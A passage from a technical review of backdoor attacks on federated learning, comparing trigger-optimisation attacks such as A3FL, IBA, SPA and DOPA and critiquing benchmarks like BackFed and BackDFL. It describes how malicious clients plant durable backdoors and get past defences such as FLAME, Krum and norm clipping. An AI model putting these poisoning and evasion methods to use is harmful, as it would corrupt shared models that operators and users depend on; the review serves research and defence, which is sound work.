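### Why a trigger can work on the client but not in the shared model

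A malicious client can tune a trigger by searching for the pattern δ that minimises

ℓ(x ⊕ δ, π; M),

averaged over its images x. Here x ⊕ δ is an image with the pattern applied, π is the attacker's label, and the loss ℓ is low when the model M gives the image that label. M is whichever model the client has at hand. The client also trains its local model on images with the pattern, so the two soon suit each other and ASR on the local model comes close to 100%.

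Averaging dilutes the effect of that training on the shared model. Suppose a model gives an image the target label when a score is above zero. With the client's pattern, the score in the shared model is −2, and local training raises it by 3. The local score is then 1, so the backdoor works on the client. If averaging over ten clients shrinks the gain to 0.3, the shared model's score is −1.7 and the backdoor fails. With the same gain, a pattern that started at −0.2 would end at 0.1 and succeed. But if honest clients then lowered the score by 0.5, that backdoor would fail too, so a lasting backdoor must start far enough above zero to survive such drops.

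Zhang, Jia and colleagues measured this gap for five attacks in *A3FL* (2023), with five malicious clients among 100 and no defence. All five attacks reached about 100% ASR on the local models. One of them, F3BA, did so as soon as the attack began, but its ASR on the shared model stayed below 20% for the first few rounds.

The researchers also blame the penalties that some attacks place on the distance between the local and shared models. These penalties make an update less conspicuous but make it harder for the client to learn the trigger. Huang's symbiosis loss includes such a penalty but gives it little weight while a new trigger still fails.

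### A3FL

An attacker cannot predict the honest clients' next updates, and may not know how the server combines them. A3FL prepares for an unfavourable case instead, a model that someone has trained specifically to ignore the trigger. The client looks for the pattern δ that minimises

ℓ(x ⊕ δ, π; G) + λ · ℓ(x ⊕ δ, π; G′),

where G is the current shared model and G′ is a copy of it. The client trains the copy to minimise ℓ(x ⊕ δ, y; G′), with y the correct label, so G′ learns to classify triggered images correctly.

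The left-hand term favours a pattern that works on the current shared model, while the other favours one that still works after the model has begun to unlearn it. The client alternates between making several small changes to the pattern and taking one training step on the copy. If the copy unlearned the trigger completely, there might be no pattern that satisfies both terms. A3FL therefore makes λ proportional to the cosine similarity between G and G′, which reduces the copy's influence as it moves away from the shared model.

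These nested loops resemble MAML's. The client holds G′ fixed while it changes the pattern, a shortcut similar to first-order MAML's. But MAML produces a model that learns new tasks quickly, while A3FL produces a trigger that is hard to unlearn, so A3FL's success is not evidence for Huang's claim about fast adaptation.

Once the client has a pattern, it trains on clean and triggered images and sends its update without boosting. If several malicious clients take part in a round, one of them computes the pattern and the others use it. This requires coordination, which Huang's threat model rules out.

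#### Set-up and success rates

The main experiments use 100 clients, ten per round, and a ResNet-18 network trained on unevenly distributed images from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. A smaller test uses FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. The attack runs from round 1,900 to 2,000, so a single malicious client takes part about ten times. By then the model has had a long time to converge, which helps the attacker. With only one or two malicious clients, every attack did worse when it was moved to the first 100 rounds.

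The trigger is a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner. Its colours change during training but its position does not, which may help explain FedBAP's good result against A3FL.

With one malicious client and norm clipping as the defence, A3FL reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.75% on CIFAR-10, while the best of four earlier attacks reached 13.9%. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested twelve defences and plain federated averaging, and A3FL had the highest ASR in most settings. It was the only attack to exceed 80% against the coordinate-wise median.

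A test with Krum suggests that A3FL succeeds because it needs very few accepted updates, not because it hides better. Krum adopts one update per round, and it selected malicious updates more often from fixed-trigger attacks than from attacks with optimised triggers. But when it selected an A3FL update, ASR quickly rose to 100%.

The attack hardly affects the main task. The largest loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.28 percentage points. However, several defences had already done great damage without any attack:

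| Server's method | Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10, no attack |
|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 92.3% |
| Norm clipping | 92.6% |
| Krum | 84.6% |
| Median | 65.6% |
| Bulyan | 39.6% |
| FedDF | 37.6% |

Bulyan discards outlying updates and then keeps values close to the median of the rest. FedDF trains the new shared model to imitate the clients' combined predictions. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 40% accuracy is too inaccurate to deploy, so beating these versions is little evidence that an attack would beat a well-configured defence. Bulyan's accuracy was probably poor because it had too few updates. It needs at least 4f + 3 to tolerate f malicious clients, and the experiment set f = 2, which requires 11, but used only ten per round.

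#### Durability

The researchers measured durability by removing the malicious clients and training for another 1,000 rounds. With norm clipping and five malicious clients, A3FL's attack success rate was still above 80% at the end. With the robust learning rate, it was 62.4%, while every other attack had dropped below 50% in fewer than 150 rounds.

A further test, with 20 malicious clients and no defence, isolates the effect of the unlearning copy G′:

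| Rounds after the attack | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger tuned to the shared model only | 100% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| Full A3FL | 100% | 97.7% | 84.7% |

The copy raises ASR by 15.6 points after 1,000 rounds, but the backdoor lasts to the end of the experiment even without it. During the attack, the copy makes almost no difference. Under norm clipping, varying its weight across a wide range, including zero, changed ASR by at most 0.5 points. The test did not include a fixed trigger, so it cannot show how much of the remaining durability comes from tuning the pattern and how much from having 20 malicious clients.

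High ASR might not require a backdoor. Even image classifiers that no one has attacked can be vulnerable to patterns that push many different pictures towards one class, and a search for δ may find one. If a tuned pattern reached 60% ASR on a model trained only by honest clients, its "lifespan" at the usual 50% threshold could be very long even though nobody had planted a backdoor. The obvious control is to apply the final pattern to such a model, trained for the same number of rounds. Zhang, Jia and colleagues do not report this control, so their figures combine the effect of the malicious updates with that of weaknesses the model would have had anyway.

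### F3BA and CerP

F3BA came slightly earlier, from Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*. The malicious client first selects a small share of the parameters in each layer that seem least important to the main task. It flips their signs wherever this makes the layer respond more strongly to the trigger. It also tunes the trigger to maximise

‖σ(z(x ⊕ δ)) − σ(z(x))‖²,

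where σ(z) is the output of the network's first layer. The pattern should therefore change that output as much as possible. Ordinary training on triggered images then connects this response to the target label.

Fang and Chen measured the contribution of each part under CRFL, the certified defence that clips the model and adds noise. After 100 rounds, ASR was:

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
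|---|---|---|
| Training on triggered images | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| With sign flips | 85.6% | 67.5% |
| With sign flips and trigger tuning | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The last two versions differ only in whether the client tunes the trigger pattern, so they compare a fixed trigger with a re-optimised one fairly directly. Tuning adds 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 32 on Tiny ImageNet. Sign flips add only one or two points after 100 rounds, although they add about 21 on Tiny ImageNet after 50.

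The experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and seven defences. F3BA got past most of the defences, but CRFL and Bulyan could still limit it. With enough added noise, CRFL stopped the attack, but the model lost nearly half of its main-task accuracy. Bulyan held ASR to about 10% on both datasets when two clients were malicious. With four, still within the number the server had allowed for, ASR rose to 61% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Tiny ImageNet. Fang and Chen recommend Bulyan or CRFL to operators who can accept losing some accuracy.

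CerP, another attack from 2023, tunes the trigger and the local model together and penalises the distance between the local and shared models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues use it as their main example of an attack whose trigger fails to transfer. With one malicious client and no defence, it reached 100% ASR on the local model but had little success on the shared one.

### Triggers made for each input

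Some attacks replace the single pattern with a generator that computes a different change for each image. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FTA*, write the triggered image as

T(x) = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖ ≤ ε,

where g is the generator and ε limits the length of the change so that people will not notice it. If the generator's output is too long, the attacker scales it down to length ε, just as norm clipping scales down an update.

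In each round it joins, a malicious client first holds the classifier fixed and trains the generator to produce image changes that make the classifier predict the target label. It then holds the generator fixed and trains the classifier on the altered images. The client saves the generator between rounds and keeps training it against each new shared model, so the triggers vary both between inputs and over time.

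Qiao and colleagues argue that a fixed patch makes the network learn a separate route from an unfamiliar feature to the target label, which leaves unusual changes in the parameters. FTA is instead designed to give triggered images internal features similar to those of genuine images in the target class, so the network can reuse connections it already has. They report an ASR above 98% and tested FTA against eight defences on four datasets.

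Trigger reconstruction can handle a switch from one patch to another by repeating the search, but per-input triggers are harder to reconstruct. With FTA there may be no small patch to find, because the change can affect the whole image and differs for each input. Qiao and colleagues therefore say that FTA evades FLIP, in which honest clients train against reconstructed patches.

IBA also uses a generator, and it limits which neurons the malicious clients poison. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing attack, reports less consistent success for IBA. IBA's ASR was 99.4% with no defence and 99.5% with norm clipping, but 21.3% with FLAME and 17.0% with FreqFed, another defence that filters updates. Main-task accuracy was also low in the FLAME run, at 64.2%.

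### Work from 2025

#### SPA

Conventional backdoor training teaches the model to output a target label, such as "dog", for any image containing the trigger. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the malicious client's local model to move the internal features of triggered images towards those of ordinary images in the target class, without using the label in this step. Another loss term keeps the features of clean images close to those produced by the shared model, since distorting the target class would hurt both the main task and the attack. The client also tunes the trigger so that the current shared model is already more likely to predict the target label.

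Zhu and colleagues used 100 clients, one of them malicious, and an attack lasting 100 rounds. SPA's ASR stayed above 98% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a traffic-sign dataset, both with no defence and with each of six defences. One of these defences, BackdoorIndicator, limited A3FL's ASR to 53.9% on CIFAR-10. With three malicious clients and no defence, SPA's ASR stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. A3FL's backdoor lasted about as long.

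Trigger tuning again made a large difference. Tuning the trigger towards the target label raised SPA's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 68.1% to 94.4%, and adding a term that keeps the trigger from distorting the target class's features raised it to 99.9%.

#### DOPA

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of testing a trigger on possible future models. A3FL trains one copy of the shared model to resist the trigger. DOPA makes several copies and trains each on a different part of the malicious client's data at a different learning rate, to imitate the variety among honest clients. It then looks for one trigger that works on all the copies.

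Each copy gives a direction in which to change the pattern. DOPA takes larger steps when these directions are more similar. It measures similarity as the average cosine similarity between pairs, counting negative values as zero. If three copies give pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3, the average is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.4.

The attacker controls one client in 100 and has 50 rounds, so it takes part in about five of them. On CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% against ten of twelve defences, one of which Qin and colleagues designed themselves. The exceptions were Krum (42.8%) and "FLT" (46.0%), which is probably FLTrust, a defence that requires the server to hold clean data. With very uneven data, ASR was above 70% against ten of the twelve, and Krum and FLT again did best.

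The backdoor's success rate stayed near 100% for 2,000 rounds under FoolsGold and under a rule based on the geometric median. The backdoor remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. Main-task accuracy mostly changed by less than half a percentage point, but it fell by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 when the server added noise.

#### Task distinction

Wang, Wang and colleagues tune the trigger to make the model's outputs for a triggered image and its clean original as different as possible. In their notation, the trigger maximises the distance

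d(f(x + T), f(x)),

which they measure by cosine similarity. This objective does not mention the target label. The client connects the trigger to the label only when it trains the local model, with a penalty on distance from the shared one. The method alternates between maximising the difference and minimising the training loss, hence the description "min-max". In text, the client chooses where to put the trigger words but picks the words by hand, so there it recomputes only their position.

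When data was uneven across clients and one malicious client took part every ten rounds for the first 200 rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) was 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on Tiny ImageNet. In a comparison with six other attacks, this attack's ASR was at least 99.75%, both with no defence and against each of six defences. A backdoor planted during the first 400 rounds lasted more than 1,000 further rounds under the FLAME defence.

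Wang, Wang and colleagues also discuss FLDetector, which checks a client's updates against its earlier ones. They found that it identified malicious clients only after the backdoor was in place. They suggest the server keep old versions of the model, so that it can undo the influence of clients it later identifies as malicious. They describe their trial of this as preliminary, and storing and recomputing models would take a lot of storage and computation in a large federation.

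This method's reasoning is almost the opposite of Zhu and colleagues'. Wang, Wang and colleagues want to separate the backdoor from the main task so that honest updates do not disturb it. Zhu and colleagues try to blend the backdoor with the main task, because they think separation makes backdoors easy to detect and quick to fade. Both groups report ASR close to 100%. A likely reason is that both attacks also tune the trigger to the current shared model, the step that made the largest difference in F3BA and brought a large gain in SPA.

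### Why the published figures do not rank the attacks

The same attack can look nearly perfect in one paper and almost useless in another. For A3FL under FLAME on CIFAR-10, three papers report:

| Source | Malicious clients | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 of 100, for 100 rounds | 98.6% |
| Qin and colleagues | 1 of 100, for 50 rounds | 8.1% |
| Qin and colleagues | 5 of 100, for 50 rounds | 17.9% |
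| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 25% of 200 | 100% |

Neither the length of the attack nor the unevenness of the data explains the difference. One client has about ten chances to take part in 100 rounds, while five clients have about 25 between them in 50 rounds, yet ASR was far lower with five clients. The data were about equally uneven in both cases. The cause may be the starting model, the settings of FLAME or the implementation of A3FL. Dao and colleagues found an error in A3FL's published code, which makes the last explanation more plausible.

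Results with very uneven data also conflict. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report that A3FL's success rate stayed above 60% under norm clipping. Qin and colleagues report 13.3% for A3FL with one malicious client and similarly uneven data, though their attack was shorter.

Weak baselines can also make a new attack look better. In the comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a fixed patch reached an ASR of only 9.4% with no defence. They say that 25% of clients were malicious in their defence tests. On the same dataset, Yan and colleagues reported 97.9% for a fixed patch under federated averaging with only 10% malicious clients. The experiments differ in other ways, but a quarter of clients failing to plant an ordinary backdoor in an undefended model suggests a problem with the baseline.

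The written conclusions do not always match the numbers either. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that FLAME and FreqFed easily weaken A3FL, but they report 100% ASR for A3FL under both. Across all the defences they tested, A3FL scored between 99.95% and 100%, much the same as the new method.

The attacks also have different trigger budgets. A3FL changes 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, while FTA can change every pixel by a small amount. A3FL's budget limits the area of the change and FTA's limits its total size, so neither is plainly larger. Comparing success rates without a common limit favours whichever attack has more freedom where the model is weak.

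If a single client can plant a lasting backdoor through FLAME in one reasonable simulation, an operator cannot assume that FLAME will stop such attacks. A new attack's higher score is much weaker evidence that it is better than an old one, because its developers chose the schedule, configured the defences and usually knew their own attack best. A ranking needs common conditions and equal effort on every attack, and some researchers took steps towards this. Qin and colleagues, for example, searched for good settings for each baseline and ran every attack with the same defence code.

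### One label at a time

The standard experiments with these attacks keep the target label fixed. The SPA paper comes closest to Huang's setting, with a test of three independent attackers that each have their own label. The attackers are active over the same period and none switches tasks, but the results are relevant to whether several backdoors interfere with each other. With conventional fixed triggers and no defence, the three reached ASRs of 0.3%, 7.4% and 87.9%. All three exceeded 90% with A3FL and 99% with SPA. Tuned triggers therefore seem to coexist much better than fixed ones.

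These results suggest that an attacker who recomputes triggers could also change the target label quickly, by searching for a pattern that makes the current shared model predict the new label. Such an attacker would have little use for meta-learning, but would have to accept whatever pattern the search produced. This method would not help an attacker who needs the model to respond to a particular text, such as "KDD", or to something that already occurs in the world, such as a green car.

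## An independent benchmark of static and re-optimised triggers

BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, runs the same tests on fixed and re-optimised triggers. It is independent of A3FL but not of IBA, because two of its four authors, Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong, co-wrote the IBA paper. BackFed's results for IBA therefore need support from other sources.

### Common conditions

Dao and colleagues let the attacker control 10% of the clients, and the server picks clients at random each round. On CIFAR-10, it picks ten of 100 clients, so a round includes one malicious client on average, and about a third of rounds include none. On FEMNIST, it picks 30 of 3,550 clients, of which about three are malicious.

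The CIFAR-10 attack starts after 2,000 rounds of honest training and lasts 300 rounds, followed by another 300 without malicious clients. The attacker therefore submits about 300 malicious updates, compared with about ten when Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested A3FL with a single malicious client. BackFed is a harder test for defences in this respect.

A malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 images in a training batch. The fixed trigger and A3FL's trigger have the same size, 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 4 × 4 on FEMNIST. Each defence first runs without an attack (for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10) so that the shared model can adjust to the defence before the malicious clients start.

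The malicious clients hold different data. Several earlier studies gave them all the same dataset, and Dao and colleagues found that this makes a large difference to Neurotoxin and to Chameleon, another attack designed for durability. When the datasets differ, the malicious updates point in different directions and change more of the parameters that honest clients use, so the model loses the backdoor sooner.

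### Errors in earlier experiments

Dao and colleagues also reviewed the code of earlier attacks. They found that A3FL's official code limits triggered inputs to values between −2 and 2, although the inputs have to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). The attack could therefore use colours twice as bright as any image can contain, or far darker than black. Correcting the error weakened the attack markedly, though Dao and colleagues don't say by how much. Their criticism depends on their statement that A3FL's inputs run from 0 to 1, because some systems rescale images so that values near −2 and 2 are valid.

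Most of the attacks they reviewed have a related fault in their code, which adds the trigger after preprocessing, whereas a real attacker can only change the picture that enters the system. In the code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade defences, a mistake in the distance calculation for the DeepSight defence made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor, so some of the measured success could be memorisation.

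Many published attacks can't be checked in this way. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports a literature search that found 31 papers proposing new attacks, 11 of them without public code. Descriptions of experiments can also be incomplete. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers that compare against the distributed backdoor attack. Eight don't specify whether the malicious clients were forced into rounds or drawn at random, and four don't give the number of malicious clients.

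### Fixed and re-optimised triggers

The main measure in BackFed is average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Some of the results were:

| Dataset and server rule | Fixed trigger | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| FEMNIST, plain averaging | 65.2% | 60.1% | 97.6% |

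On CIFAR-10, recomputing the trigger gives the attacker a clear advantage, though a smaller one where the fixed trigger already does well. A3FL leads the fixed trigger by 39 points under plain averaging, but by 17 under the trimmed mean, where the fixed trigger reaches 82.6%, and by 14 under FoolsGold, where it reaches 86.5%.

The server's learning rate could explain why a fixed trigger does better against these defences than against no defence. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for every defence that has a server learning rate. Plain averaging may have run at the same rate, while rules such as the trimmed mean could have moved the model by a full step. In a separate test, they found that a higher rate makes a fixed-trigger attack succeed faster but also makes the backdoor fade faster. The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. The fixed backdoor had a lifespan of 263 rounds under plain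 averaging, but 20 under the trimmed mean and 30 under FoolsGold. Comparing the two triggers under one server rule is therefore safer than comparing server rules.

A3FL has no general advantage on FEMNIST. Its ASR is slightly lower than the fixed trigger's under plain averaging, norm clipping and FoolsGold, and higher by less than a point under the trimmed mean. Its largest advantage is under the median, where its ASR is 53.7% compared with 26.4% for the fixed trigger. However, its backdoor tends to last longer, for example 175 rounds under FoolsGold compared with 130.

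Dao and colleagues attribute the weaker result to FEMNIST's small greyscale images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger. A 4 × 4 greyscale patch has 16 values to adjust, whereas a 5 × 5 colour patch has 75. They give the same explanation for IBA, but IBA still reaches 97.6%. IBA can change the whole image, so patch size doesn't limit it in the same way.

#### The robust learning rate

On CIFAR-10, the robust learning rate is the only server rule that keeps IBA below 100%, but it is hard to tell how much protection it gives because its results vary greatly during a run. The fixed trigger averages only 11.3% over the last 30 attack rounds, yet its ASR reaches 100% at some point, as it does for all five kinds of attack Dao and colleagues tested. Its reported lifespan is 97 rounds, which is surprising for a backdoor that was mostly below 50% just before the attack ended. Either ASR rose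 again at the end, or the count includes later rounds in which it happened to exceed 50%.

An unstable model could produce these swings by occasionally giving the target label to nearly every picture, with or without the trigger. Without any attack, Dao and colleagues measured main-task accuracy of 74.8% with plain averaging but 27.9% with the robust learning rate, which is too low for the model to be of much use even if every attack failed.

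#### Boosted static triggers

The benchmark includes a test of boosting, in which all the malicious clients attack in one round. On CIFAR-10, the fixed trigger reached 99.4% under plain averaging but 0.0% under norm clipping and 0.8% under the trimmed mean. Without boosting but with 300 rounds to attack, it reached 48.9% under norm clipping and 82.6% under the trimmed mean. Under Krum, however, the boosted attack did better, reaching 75.8% compared with 5.1% for the longer one. According to Dao and colleagues, Krum selects the boosted updates because they are close to one another, even though they are far from the honest ones. Huang's attack combines boosting with repeated participation, so neither test alone would be enough to evaluate it.

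Static triggers can also last. The malicious clients used boosting to teach a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts to follow "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". ASR stayed above 95% for all 200 rounds after the attack. The conventional Reddit backdoor in the Neurotoxin experiments fell below 50% in 11 rounds, but that attacker did not control 10% of the clients.

### Do re-optimised triggers evade the detectors?

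Dao and colleagues conclude that A3FL and IBA defeat all anomaly detectors, meaning defences that try to identify malicious updates and remove them. They say that precision and recall fall to "near-random or ineffective levels". Recall is the share of malicious updates that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious. Their own CIFAR-10 results don't show such a general fall. The table gives recall, followed by ASR over the last 30 attack rounds:

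| Detector | Fixed trigger | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 12.2% | 84.5% / 60.5% | 81.8% / 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% / 81.6% | 93.5% / 17.2% | 99.3% / 100% |
| FLAME | 11.5% / 84.2% | 10.3% / 99.6% | 11.1% / 100% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 96.9% | 1.2% / 100% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% / 51.9% | 20.0% / 93.5% | 20.0% / 100% |

Only DeepSight becomes clearly worse at finding malicious updates when the trigger is re-optimised, and it already found few with the fixed trigger. BackdoorIndicator finds more of them. It limits A3FL to 17.2%, whereas the fixed trigger reaches 81.6%, so the conclusion about A3FL is wrong for that detector.

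Multi-Krum detects more than 80% of the malicious updates whichever trigger the attacker uses. Dao and colleagues give it a considerable advantage by supplying the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. When that number is zero, Multi-Krum removes nothing, so it has no false alarms in those rounds.

The re-optimised triggers reach a higher ASR here even though their updates are no better hidden from Multi-Krum. With about 300 malicious updates in total, Multi-Krum misses roughly 50 for each trigger, and these lead to an ASR of 12.2% with the fixed trigger, 60.5% with A3FL and 100% with IBA.

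BackdoorIndicator catches nearly every malicious update from A3FL partly because it rejects nearly every update. In rounds without malicious clients, it flags 99.1% of honest updates. Main-task accuracy without an attack is 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

A detector can help the attacker if it removes benign updates at a higher rate than malicious ones. In CIFAR-10 rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of the clients are malicious on average, so flagging updates at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision against the fixed trigger is 4.1%. Of every 1,000 updates in such rounds, FLAME would remove about 420, but only 17 of the roughly 150 malicious ones. This would raise the malicious share of the remaining updates from 15% to about 23%. Dao and colleagues caution that FLAME is sensitive to the settings of its clustering step, so this result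 may reflect their configuration more than the method.

A3FL and IBA differ more clearly on FEMNIST. DeepSight detects 93.7% of the malicious updates with both the fixed trigger and A3FL, but only 31.4% with IBA. Multi-Krum detects 26.3% with the fixed trigger, 13.9% with A3FL and 0.2% with IBA. IBA's updates seem hard to detect on this dataset, which supports the benchmark's conclusion for IBA but not for A3FL in general.

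### Triggers that work on a clean model

Dao and colleagues report that with optimised triggers, ASR on CIFAR-10 was as high as 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything. They give IBA as an example but don't report separate figures for A3FL and IBA.

A tuned trigger can therefore succeed partly without a backdoor, as suggested earlier for A3FL. It acts in part as an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input that makes an unpoisoned model give a wrong answer. Here it does this by imitating features of the target class. An attacker can search for such a perturbation using the shared model, without sending any malicious updates.

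Filtering out malicious updates can't remove this part of the attack. If a trigger has an ASR of 60% on a clean model, a perfect detector would leave it at about 60%. The published result would look like a serious failure of the defence even though the model contained no backdoor. Lowering the ASR further would require making the model less sensitive to such changes, as FLIP and FedBAP are designed to do for patches.

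Lifespan has the same problem, since such a trigger could stay above the 50% threshold indefinitely. IBA's lifespan on CIFAR-10 is 299 rounds under seven of the eight server rules that Dao and colleagues tested, including plain averaging. The test lasted only 300 rounds, and lifespan doesn't measure how much of the poisoned training survived.

#### A control

The clean-model test suggested earlier for A3FL could separate the two effects if researchers subtracted its result:

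gain from poisoning = ASR on the attacked model − ASR on the clean model.

The clean model should have the same starting point, client draws, defence and number of rounds as the poisoned model. The clients that are malicious in the poisoned run should train honestly on the same data, so that poisoning is the only difference.

A re-optimised trigger may do poorly on the clean model only because the attacker tuned it to a poisoned one. A stricter control would let the attacker optimise a new pattern against the clean model, with the same size limit and number of optimisation steps. The result measures what the attacker could have achieved without poisoning, so it is the better figure to subtract.

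Suppose a fixed trigger has an ASR of 3% on a clean CIFAR-10 model and IBA's trigger has 60%. Based on BackFed's plain-averaging results, poisoning would add 55 points to the fixed trigger's ASR and 40 to IBA's. IBA would still be the more dangerous attack, but less of its success would come from the backdoor.

The subtraction favours triggers with a low starting point. IBA, for example, could not have gained more than 40 points. Researchers should therefore report both ASRs as well as the difference. It also helps to calculate the share of initially unsuccessful inputs that the poisoning converts, which here is 57% (55.2/97) for the fixed trigger and 100% (40/40) for IBA.

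The control could also change the conclusion about a defence. With the robust learning rate, IBA's ASR is 60.8%, close to the 60% that Dao and colleagues saw before poisoning. The defence may have blocked nearly all of the backdoor, or it may have produced an unstable model whose ASR happened to average about 60%. Measuring ASR on a clean model trained under the same rule would help distinguish these explanations.

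The lifespan threshold could be the clean-model ASR plus half of the gain from poisoning at the end of the attack. With a clean ASR of 60% and an attacked ASR of 100%, the backdoor's lifespan would end when ASR fell below 80%. The clean-model ASR should come from the same round, since honest training can also change how vulnerable the model is.

### Why the distributed attack did poorly

In BackFed, the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, did worse than the fixed trigger. Under plain averaging, its ASR was 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for the fixed trigger. The complete trigger had the same number of pixels in both attacks.

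Dao and colleagues attribute this to how the server selects clients. In the original experiments, all the malicious clients took part together. When the server draws clients at random, a round may include a client with one piece of the trigger but not the clients with the other pieces, so the pieces don't reinforce one another. When Dao and colleagues restored the original conditions, the attack became stronger and more durable.

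Random selection is probably only part of the explanation. Lian and colleagues also drew clients at random, and on CIFAR-10 the split trigger had nearly the same ASR as the complete one at the end of the attack, though it faded faster afterwards. They point out that BackFed gives both attacks the same number of malicious clients, but under the distributed attack each poisoned image carries only one piece of the trigger. The model therefore gets a weaker signal.

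The amount of local training also matters. On small networks trained on MNIST and on clothing images, Lian and colleagues found that the split trigger trailed the complete one by up to 56 points when malicious clients made two passes over their data, but the model usually learned the split trigger with four or six passes. When they chose the best number of passes for each attack, the split trigger did at least as well as the complete one. BackFed's FEMNIST model is also a small network, so its 0.2% result may partly reflect too little training on a weak signal.

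### Other benchmarks

In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) compare A3FL and IBA in decentralised federations, where clients exchange models directly instead of through a server. None of them co-wrote the paper on either attack. Their main experiment has 20 clients, three of them malicious, and each client exchanges models with ten others in every round. They report the highest ASR among the honest clients.

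Averaged over 13 defences and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the results were:

| Data across clients | Neurotoxin | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed | 22% | 33% | 57% |
| Unevenly distributed | 35% | 52% | 74% |

This supports BackFed's finding that IBA is the strongest of these attacks. It is less useful for comparing static and re-optimised triggers, because Neurotoxin uses a static trigger but also changes how the malicious client trains. Bouchiha and colleagues also tested an ordinary fixed patch, the distributed attack and boosting, but left out the results for brevity, saying only that these static attacks were generally less effective.

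On CIFAR-10, IBA reached at least 67.7% against every defence, even with evenly distributed data. On traffic signs with evenly distributed data, six defences held it to 10% or less. Bouchiha and colleagues think CIFAR-10 models have a weakness that IBA exploits regardless of how clients combine their models. One would expect this from a trigger that already works on a clean model.

The lowest ASR across the defences gives a rough upper limit for that clean-model effect. This assumes that poisoning never makes the trigger less effective and that the defended models are about as vulnerable as an undefended one. For IBA, the limit is 67.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 4.4% on traffic signs. For A3FL on CIFAR-10, it is 18.4%, close to the 17.2% that BackdoorIndicator allowed in BackFed. The ASR of 60% before poisoning may therefore come mostly from IBA-type triggers, while A3FL's patch may have a smaller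 effect. Testing the triggers on a clean model would give much better evidence than these comparisons.

Uneven data weakens several defences considerably. With Multi-Krum, IBA reached 4.6% on traffic signs when the data were evenly distributed and 84.1% when they were not. Bouchiha and colleagues say that only UBAR and their own ABALANCE kept IBA below 50% in the uneven case, but their table also lists SPP at 39.7%.

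The two benchmarks give conflicting results for FLAME. It had the lowest average ASR of the 13 defences in BackDFL, but in BackFed it removed mostly honest updates and allowed an ASR of at least 84% on CIFAR-10 with all three triggers in the table. The federations differ in structure and in the number of malicious clients per round, and FLAME's clustering settings may also differ, so FLAME should not be judged on either benchmark alone.

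Poor comparisons are also a problem in vertical federated learning, where participants hold different information about the same people or items. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes inconsistent settings, unrealistic datasets and missing code in that area and introduces a separate benchmark to address them.

Neither BackFed nor BackDFL includes task switching. BackFed's 300-round attack would be long enough to switch to a new trigger and label at round 150. Researchers would need to measure the new trigger's ASR just before the switch and on a clean model, because an optimised trigger might produce the new label before any client trains on it.

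## Experiments in which the federation or the defender meta-learns

In Huang's proposal, meta-learning is meant to help the malicious clients. Other researchers have studied federations whose honest clients deliberately meta-learn, and servers that use meta-learning to choose a defence. Their experiments test how well a backdoor survives adaptation and how well a defence adapts to an attack it was not built for, but none of them replaces one backdoor task with another.

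### Attacking a model built for adaptation

Federated meta-learning suits clients with different classes. One user may want to recognise friends and another relatives, but both need a model that can learn new faces from a few pictures. Each client runs Reptile on its own data, using small five-class tasks, and the server combines the updates as usual. A user then fine-tunes the shared model on a few labelled pictures from the classes that matter to them.

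This last step might remove a backdoor, since the user's pictures are clean. Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, tested this with four clients, one of them malicious. The server drew three clients per round. Honest clients first trained the model to a high accuracy. The malicious client then joined for a single round and multiplied its update by three to cancel the averaging. It had trained on images of one class, stamped with a mark and labelled as another class. With mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the attacker wanted the model to label marked sailing boats as arctic foxes. The other dataset, Omniglot, contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The 2022 journal version, *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* by Chen, Babakniya and colleagues, adds CelebA, a set of celebrity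 photographs, and uses a black cowboy hat as the trigger there.

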